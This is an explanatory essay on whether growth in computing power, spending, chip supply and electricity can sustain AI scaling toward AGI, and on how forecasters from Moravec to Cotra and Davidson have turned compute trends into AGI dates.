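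Dettmers turned to quantum computers only because he had rejected everything else, and he worried that nobody could feed them data quickly enough. His list of alternatives is also incomplete. A reader commenting on his 2025 essay complained that it ignores analog hardware, although no analog chip has yet run a leading language model.

Some philosophers and neuroscientists connect minds with living matter for reasons unrelated to the amount of computation. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, which he thought depends on the causal powers of brains. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests that consciousness may depend on being alive, because brains evolved to regulate bodies that have to keep themselves alive.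 Both could be right and a machine could still do all the intellectual work that people do, because the man in Searle's room still gives the right answers and Seth distinguishes intelligence from consciousness.

### How much the definition of AGI matters

In 2020 Dettmers counted a system as AGI only if it responded as a competent human would, without "silly" mistakes. He said that if AGI only had to solve problems better than humans on average, his forecast would be close to that of Ethan Perez, another AI researcher in the thread. Perez gave a 25% chance that existing techniques would lead to AGI, most likely between 2024 and 2037. Otherwise he thought AGI would need breakthroughs that could come at any time this century, and he gave a 15% chance that it would arrive after 2100.

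So changing the definition of AGI was enough to move Dettmers from "never after 2037" to "probably this century". His physical premises don't explain why a machine would need a brain's density of computation to avoid silly mistakes but not to outperform people on average. Such mistakes may depend more on how a model learns than on how many FLOP it uses.

In his 2025 essay, Dettmers uses a different requirement, that AGI must also be able to do physical work. He argues that robots will have a limited impact because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect, and because most of the jobs that factories haven't automated aren't worth automating. He mentions sewing sleeves onto T-shirts and unloading a dishwasher. These are judgements about cost and demand, not limits on computation.

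Dettmers's stricter requirement also obscures how much he and Fu agree on. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both recommended using AI agents now, and Fu said that agents could already help write GPU kernels, some of the hardest code in his field. A machine that could do every programmer's and scientist's work but couldn't sew on a sleeve would fail Dettmers's test, even though most compute-based forecasts are meant to predict when machines will be able to do that intellectual work.

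## Can money, power and chip production keep pace?

The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that chip factories and power grids could support a run 400 times as large by 2030. If training runs grow fivefold a year, they would reach that size around early 2029. Supplies of chips and electricity have so far grown fast enough to support that pace, but three of the four companies that spend the most on data centres now spend more cash than they take in.

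### The ceilings for 2030

The estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which looked at four possible limits on training runs. Epoch AI assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that a single developer could get only 10 to 40% of the available chips and power.

| Constraint | Expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
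| Power at linked sites across the US | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within each training step | Networks like today's | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. Text could also run short. The largest known datasets held about 15 trillion tokens, while the indexed web held about 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as many. Developers normally increase model size in proportion to the amount of text, so training on 30 times as much would take 900 times as much computation, or up to about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected images, video and AI-generated text to supply the rest of the data needed for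 a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

Another Epoch AI study, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, gives a lower figure for one of these limits. It estimates that traffic between chips starts to limit training runs beyond 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a size that fivefold growth would reach in late 2027. Developers might get past that point by using much larger batches.

Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the largest training runs will reach 10^29 FLOP by 2030, on clusters that cost about $200 billion. The table shows when runs would reach each size if they grew steadily from Grok 4's release in July 2025.

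| Growth per year | 10^29 FLOP | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | Late 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 4× | Spring 2029 | Late 2029 |
| 2.5× | Spring 2031 | Early 2032 |

The last row assumes that runs grow only as fast as the supply of AI computing. For now they can grow faster, because a leading run uses only a small share of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that such a run used about 2.5% while it lasted. If runs grow fivefold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year, to 20% in 2028 and 40% in 2029. Epoch AI guessed in a 2024 study that the best-supplied company could put about 26% of US AI data-centre power into one run. If the same share applies worldwide, runs would reach it around the beginning of 2029, and after that they could grow only as fast as the supply.

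*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an internet forum, gives a similar date. It argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so an increase as large as the one in the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

### Electricity and the grid

A data centre needs about 1,700 watts of capacity for each H100, because servers, networking and cooling use power as well as the chip. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI started from that figure to estimate the power for a run 5,000 times as large:

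27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 gigawatts

The factor of 4 accounts for more efficient chips, the 2 for using fewer bits per number, and the 3 for longer training runs. The 3 now looks doubtful, because Epoch AI reported in 2025 that leading runs seemed to have settled at about two months. If runs stay as long as Llama 3.1's 72 days, the same computation will need about 17 gigawatts.

In 2025 the largest AI supercomputer Epoch AI knew of was xAI's first Colossus data centre, at about 300 megawatts. The power of the largest supercomputer has doubled every ten months, and at that rate it would reach about 1 gigawatt around the end of 2026 and 6 gigawatts in 2029. Developers can also combine sites. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. But Epoch AI's *Power demands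 of frontier AI training* says that training, experiments and serving users each take roughly a third of AI power, so each company would have only about 2 gigawatts for training.

Six gigawatts is only 0.5% of US generating capacity, but connecting that much demand to the grid is harder than generating the power. A grid operator first has to check whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and often has to upgrade them. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study, a new transmission line takes about ten years and a transformer up to two. New power stations waited an average of five years for a connection. Since a gas plant or solar farm can take less than two years to build, some developers generate power on site instead.

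Developers can afford to pay a lot to avoid the wait. Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas plants would add at most about 20% to the cost of H100s. It expected that share to double by 2030 because it assumed the price of a given amount of computing would fall faster than the energy it uses. The two have fallen at about the same rate, so the share may rise by less.

On 18 June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform the way they connect data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The main Texas grid is outside the commission's authority, but a 2025 state law lets its operator cut off large new users in an emergency.

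Microsoft cut its 2026 budget for buildings and equipment from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). But construction is far ahead of Epoch AI's 2024 projection of about 30 gigawatts for US AI data centres by 2030. SemiAnalysis counts 60 gigawatts under construction, though not all of it will be for AI.

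### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid by putting data centres in space. A satellite that orbits above the line between day and night gets almost constant sunlight. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, for which it plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. The start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 chip into orbit the same month.

Generating six gigawatts in orbit would take about 15 square kilometres of solar panels, if they turned 30% of the sunlight into electricity. The satellites would also need about 7 square kilometres of radiators, because in a vacuum they can lose heat only by radiating it. At 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which would be light for a satellite, the equipment would weigh 60,000 tonnes. Launching it would cost about $180 billion at $3,000 per kilogram, roughly today's price, or $12 billion at $200 per kilogram, which Google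 thinks is possible by the mid-2030s.

By then, builders on Earth will have had a decade to expand the grid. Data centres in orbit would also need just as many scarce chips, which technicians couldn't easily repair or replace.

### Packaging and memory

After an AI processor is made, TSMC places it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a piece of silicon with very fine wiring, a process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found in 2024 that H100s would use only about 5% of the output of TSMC's 5-nanometre production lines, so TSMC could make enough processors, but packaging and memory limited the number of finished chips.

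TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000 a month at the end of 2024, and then by 60% a year through 2026. Memory makers increased their output of high-bandwidth memory largely by converting production lines that made ordinary memory, leaving less of that memory for phones and computers. Epoch AI later found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory were still the bottlenecks in 2025.

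Memory was still scarce in late 2026. Micron, one of the main producers, had already sold more than 75% of its output for the 2027 financial year and would not say when supply would catch up with demand, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. Its quarterly revenue was almost five times that of a year earlier. No memory maker can expand production that fast, so much of the increase probably came from higher prices.

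Chip production has so far kept pace with Epoch AI's projection despite the shortages. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, the world needs about 100 million. Chip designers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and if the total keeps growing at the latest rate of 2.6-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in autumn 2027. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Google's chips alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before. So far, shortages have mainly affected who gets chips and what they pay. In May, Epoch AI reported that the cost of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% during the year.

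OpenAI's Sam Altman has warned that chipmakers could build too much capacity. According to Fakti.bg, he thinks several of them are planning their production around the same orders from a few customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, some new factories could stand idle, and their owners would be slower to build more.

### Why larger projects take longer

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth will slow because large projects take longer to prepare. A thousandfold increase in computing would cost far too much to risk in one go, so investors pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns and then decide whether to continue. Each stage takes longer than the one before:

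| What the developer has to do | Investment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

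Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect the longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

These delays add up. Suppose OpenAI grows 2.2-fold per round, the first round takes a year, and each tenfold increase adds a year of delay. Since 2.2-fold is about a third of the way to tenfold on a logarithmic scale, each round takes about four months longer than the last. OpenAI would then reach a trillion dollars in 9.3 years instead of 5.3, which moves the date from late 2030 to late 2034. If a tenfold increase added only four months, the date would be early 2032. Edelman and Ho consider four months plausible, and note that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in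 122 days.

### The spending of 2026

Spending in 2026 grew faster than Edelman and Ho's argument suggests. They calculated the 2.2-fold rate from OpenAI's yearly spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that in 2026 OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 amount. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter.

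OpenAI also kept raising its planned spending on computing. In February it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion by 2030. A reported increase in July would take that to $750 billion (Hess, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, 2026), and a presentation from the same month put the total at $856 billion (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026).

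Edelman and Ho were right that large projects need long preparation, but AI companies have ordered the next stage before seeing the results of the last. Anthropic links its recent growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company has committed to spend up to $567 billion on computing, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Of that, $125 billion to $150 billion is for capacity that should become available between 2028 and 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

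OpenAI's signed contracts suggest slower growth than its plans. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that a Bernstein analyst added up the contracts and got $614 billion by 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. On those figures, OpenAI's total spending would pass a trillion dollars in 2033 at the earliest, though new contracts could bring that forward and construction delays could push it back. Owning or renting a trillion dollars' worth of chips at once would take longer than spending that much over several years. One year of fast spending therefore doesn't refute Edelman and Ho, especially since the longest delays in their table come at a scale that no developer has reached.

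Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build much of the capacity that AI developers use. Together they spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, a little less than the $770 billion that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected from the trend. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. SpaceX plans to raise its spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

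The four companies can no longer pay for all of this out of their profits. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is raising $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is considering $95 billion. The four and Oracle also issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

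Further growth therefore depends more on shareholders and lenders, who have become more cautious. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after publishing their results at the end of October. Business Standard attributes this to concern about whether AI spending will pay off, but also to weak growth in Google's search business.

### What another tenfold increase would cost

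A $200 billion cluster could train a model with 10^29 FLOP. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, and if the whole cluster lasts that long, it would cost about $33 billion a year. The training run would need about 3 gigawatts, which adds $2.6 billion a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total of $36 billion leaves out staff, interest and profit. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $46 billion a year, so the company could pay for such a cluster if its sales kept growing quickly for another two or three years.

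The next tenfold increase, to 10^30 FLOP, would be much harder. At fivefold annual growth, it would come 1.4 years later, with chips providing about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar. The cluster would cost around $1.3 trillion, or about $240 billion a year including electricity. The entire generative-AI industry now earns almost $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

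For the world as a whole, the cost of a tenfold increase in computing depends on how quickly it happens. The industry invests about $1 trillion a year in AI, and world output is about $120 trillion. The table shows what the industry would have to spend each year to buy ten times as much computing as it does now, if price-performance keeps improving by 32% a year.

| Time to reach tenfold | Gain from better chips | Spending per year | Share of today's world output |
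|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 years (5× a year) | 1.5× | $6.7 trillion | 5.6% |
| 2.5 years (2.5× a year) | 2× | $5 trillion | 4.2% |
| 5 years (1.6× a year) | 4× | $2.5 trillion | 2.1% |
| 8.3 years (1.3× a year) | 10× | $1 trillion | 0.8% |

To sustain any of these amounts, AI would eventually have to bring in at least as much each year, after running costs, as the industry invests. Investment of $5 trillion a year would require 25 times what generative AI earns today, which would take about three years to reach if revenue tripled every year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has grown faster than that. You and Bye estimate that it rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, though the total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full. Like investment, revenue can't keep growing this fast for long. They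 calculate that if it tripled every year, it would equal the world economy in about six years.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent only $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers, Tom's Hardware reports. But its five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annual revenue at the second quarter's pace. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, while its revenue triples to $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

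OpenAI's growth may already have stalled. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile blog post about a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI's revenue stayed at an annual rate of about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November. Two months is too short to establish a trend, but lenders will watch these figures closely if OpenAI needs revenue to triple in 2027.

### Deliberate slowdowns

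Developers or governments could also slow the growth of computing on purpose. Epoch AI lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend, and Fitzgerald expects a trillion dollars of spending in 2027 only if there is no serious "pacing" of the AI market. A developer that pauses a training run for two months because a model behaved unsafely loses about two months, and may make up some of that time because new chips keep arriving during the pause. Stopping the construction of data centres would have a longer effect, because projects that take two or three years would all finish later. A legal limit on the size of training runs would restrict them for as long as it lasted, however many chips companies had. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but it doesn't limit the size of a run.

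## How have forecasters turned computing power into an AGI date?

Since the 1970s, forecasters have used computing power to predict when human-level machines will arrive. The first forecasters asked when a computer as fast as a brain would become affordable. Later ones asked when a developer could afford to train a model that matches a brain, which takes far more computing. Their dates depended heavily on how fast they expected spending to grow and chips and algorithms to improve.

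### The price of a brain-scale computer

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec, the roboticist who later estimated the brain's computing speed from the retina, found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple computer vision. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field only lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec disagreed and started working out how much computing a brain does and when it would be affordable. His forecasts, as Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), changed several times:

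| When he made it | Brain's speed (operations per second) | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked processors, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The first two dates assumed a crash programme like Apollo or the work of the nuclear weapons laboratories, but nobody started one. Moravec got the other two by extrapolating the historical fall in the price of computing. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* estimates that matching one retina takes a million detections of edges or movement, ten times a second, with 100 computer instructions for each detection. He then scaled this up to the whole brain by volume instead of number of neurons, which made his estimate ten times higher.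 The date barely changed, because the price of computing had started to fall faster in the 1990s.

Moravec's price trend held up fairly well. Grace (2015) found that a billion FLOP/s cost about $3, versus about $1 on his graph. In late 2022 Nvidia released a $1,599 graphics card, the RTX 4090, that runs at about 1.65 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. By that measure, the speed he estimated for a brain cost $1,000 eight years earlier than he predicted. But the card's price excludes the rest of the computer, and its 24 gigabytes of memory are a tiny fraction of the 100 terabytes he thought a brain holds.

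The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of this kind. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the brain at 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. He predicted human-level AI in 2029, allowing time for neuroscientists to work out the brain's methods and for programmers to copy them. His hardware forecast was too optimistic, since even the RTX 4090 graphics card provides only about a hundredth of that computing power per dollar.

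A computer as fast as a brain still needs a trained model to have a brain's abilities, and neither forecast included the computation needed for that training. At 10^14 FLOP/s, Moravec's $1,000 computer would need about 95 years to repeat GPT-3's training and 160,000 years to repeat Grok 4's. According to the wiki page *Bio Anchors*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, says Moravec was wrong because he left out the training phase.

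### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to directly estimate the cost of training a "transformative" model and when a developer could afford it. A model is transformative in this sense if its copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That isn't quite the definition of AGI, but most people who discuss her forecast treat it as a date for AGI.

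Cotra took the brain as proof that some amount of training produces general intelligence. Nobody knows what counts as a brain's training, so she used six possible answers, called anchors. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI's summary of her report and apply to the AI methods of 2020.

| Anchor | What it assumes training takes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
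| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like network that learns from examples of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 65% for all three networks |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples of 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | Included above |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples of a million to a billion seconds | 10^37 | Included above |
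| Evolution | All the computing nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime anchor is much higher than the 10^24 FLOP that a brain would do in 32 years by Carlsmith's middle estimate. Cotra raised it partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. A low figure would also have implied a good chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's would be transformative, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, clearly was not.

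For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm. If neurons have existed for a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, her total of 10^41 FLOP works out to roughly 3,000 FLOP/s per animal.

The three network anchors use a longer calculation:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

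A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for a language model is three or four words. Cotra based the first term, FLOP per subjective second, on estimates of the brain's speed, and the number of examples on how data needs grow with a network's size. The middle term, which she called the effective horizon length, is how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives an answer almost immediately, while a business plan may take years to succeed or fail. One way to get the short-horizon figure is to multiply 10^16 FLOP per subjective second by 30 seconds per example and 3 × 10^14 examples. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty because it could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds.

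To turn these amounts into dates, she made three projections:

- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

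After 2025, these rates together increase effective compute about 2.4-fold a year (1.32 × 1.41 × 1.3). Cotra took the chance of transformative AI by a given year to be the share of her range of compute requirements that someone could afford by then. This gave 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting false precision.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that the model had given about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. She moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had come to think AI could be transformative without doing every job, as long as it could speed up research.

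### When AI speeds up its own research

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built that idea into a model in 2023. According to Open Philanthropy, he asked how long AI would take to go from readily doing 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson estimated the computation AGI needs as Cotra did, but split research on chips and software into many tasks that AI gradually takes over.

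This creates a feedback loop. More effective compute lets AI do more of the research, which improves chips and algorithms and so raises effective compute again. In Davidson's model, doubling software research effort makes software about 2.4 times as efficient (2^1.25). Davidson also assumed that investment would surge once AI could do about a fifth of the work, because people would see how much money it could make.

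Davidson's central estimate was that going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute. At 2.4-fold growth a year, that would take more than ten years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the feedback and the extra investment shorten this to about three years, and AI becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Adding the feedback to Cotra's framework moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

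### Why both dates now look late

In February 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed both forecasts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared Davidson's inputs with measurements from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computing, but they left out the growth in the length of training runs. Their big mistake was to expect algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when they actually became about 3 times as efficient.

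Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and AGI in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude. The formula in the first section gives the number of years needed to close it. The table corrects one input at a time. Its last column shows how much physical computation the final training run would take, with better algorithms closing the rest of the gap.

| Growth in computing used | Growth in algorithms | Combined, per year | Years to cross | Date | Final run (FLOP) |
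|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (2.8×) | Forecast (1.3×) | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 | 10^33 |
| Actual (3.6×) | Forecast (1.3×) | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 | 3 × 10^33 |
| Forecast (2.8×) | Actual (3×) | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 | 2 × 10^29 |
| Actual (3.6×) | Actual (3×) | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 | 9 × 10^29 |

The first row's date is earlier than Cotra's median because she expected growth to slow after 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the forecasts' underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth. This underestimate also made the hardware problem look much harder. On Nvidia's Rubin chips, a training run of 10^33 FLOP would use about five times as much electricity as the world generates in a year, while a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP would use less than 1% of a year's generation.

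Cotra had warned that she knew little about algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by OpenAI's Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that by 2019 an image-recognition model could match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, with 44 times less training computation. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, which is 1.7-fold progress a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can work directly on a narrow test like AlexNet's but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. If she had used the 1.7-fold rate, the crossing would have taken 18 years. The rest of the error came from the study's choice of task. According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made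 the obvious improvements.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but faster growth explains only part of the change from 2040, the default in the model's online version. Faster growth alone moved the date for full automation to late 2034. Crox also lowered the computation needed for AGI from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, measured with 2022 algorithms. He reasoned that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and that Davidson's estimates put full automation about five orders of magnitude above them. The two changes together gave late 2028, and averaging over scenarios that include slower growth gave 2030.

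Crox admitted that the 2.5% figure is hard to support with data. The 2030 date therefore depends partly on his judgement of what AI could do in 2024, and correcting the growth rates alone would not have produced that date.

We also can't yet tell how wrong Cotra and Davidson were about when AGI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived. Alexander compares their dates with current forecasts, which could also be wrong. The measurements of effective compute are better evidence, and they show that both models underestimated its growth.

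Cotra's model also made early dates look too unlikely, giving less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive as soon as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra used a wide range for the computation AGI needs but single values for price and algorithmic trends. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that her range of requirements covers more than 20 orders of magnitude and that she spent most of her time on it.

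The choice of anchor matters less when computing power grows faster. Moving from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor changes the date by 23 years at 3.6-fold growth, but by less than 13 years at 10.7-fold growth.

### Does biology tell us what machines need?

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken. In his view, the amount of computing done by brains or by evolution is a poor guide to how much a machine needs, because a machine may use its computation in a completely different way. He also expected a new paradigm that forecasters could not model as a steady rate of algorithmic progress. For example, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could by 1920, and a trend in the efficiency of earlier machines would not have predicted the change.

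He expected AGI before 2050 for the same reason. Either deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would succeed early, or researchers would have decades to find a better method that would overtake it. Alexander thinks this argument has held up well, but that the new method has not appeared. So far, the gains from larger training runs have mostly been predictable.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set limits on the date. Training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force way to reach AGI, so the date when someone could afford it is a rough latest date, and any better method would bring AGI sooner. This answers much of Yudkowsky's objection, but only if a large enough run would produce AGI. On this reading, AGI in the 2030s wouldn't contradict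 Cotra's model, although it would show that her median was a poor best guess.

A critic who replied to Alexander in 2026 thought Alexander had not been critical enough of the method. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each guess is nearly right. If five guesses are each off by about a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. But one guess with no connection to reality can ruin the answer. The critic saw the evolution anchor as a warning sign, because the computing done by nematodes has no obvious bearing on how to train an AI model.

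Alexander argues that the strange anchors hardly matter because the high and low ones cancel out and the model gives almost the same dates with only the most plausible anchor. The critic was not persuaded, arguing that nobody would trust the rest of an economist's growth forecast if it included both the end of the world and the arrival of generous aliens, even if those extremes cancelled out. The criticism is fair for the estimate of how much computing power AGI requires, but it applies less to the growth rates, which researchers can measure and which caused the known error.

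Alexander and the critic also disagree about whether the new paradigm has already arrived. Since 2024 developers have improved models by letting them reason at length before they answer, which uses more computing each time the model runs. The critic calls this the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted, and notes that GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers the change too small to show up across twelve orders of magnitude. Another participant estimated that longer reasoning had produced about two years of progress almost for free, but that it soon costs more than hiring people. If so, longer reasoning explains some of the recent speed-up but won't keep adding to it at the same rate.

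The economist David Roodman reviewed Cotra's draft in 2020 and objected to how she combined the anchors. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* quotes his argument that two normal distributions for the same quantity should combine into one. Suppose one anchor gives 10^30 FLOP and another 10^36, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Cotra's weighted mixture would keep both peaks and a wide range. Treating the anchors as two independent measurements would give a single peak at 10^33, with a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude, and make both 10^30 and 10^36 unlikely. A mixture makes more sense if at most one anchor is right, which is how Cotra presented them.

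### Is it just Moore's law?

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was mostly a complicated way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even a simulation of evolution becomes affordable. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is still useful because it calculates a date from them. He expects AGI to arrive before Moore's law breaks down.

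Nostalgebraist's objection is stronger against Cotra's original forecast than against today's. If spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, it reaches 1% of US GDP, about $300 billion, around 2041. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, so nearly all further growth has to come from cheaper computing and better algorithms. If the price of computing halved every 2.5 years from 2020 to 2052, it would fall by a factor of about 7,000.

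Silicon may not be able to deliver that. Ho and colleagues estimated that CMOS chips could become at most about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100. Even if such chips were free, the electricity they used would keep the cost of computing from falling below about 1/2,300 of its cost on an H100 at 2023 prices, unless electricity became cheaper or developers used numbers with fewer bits.

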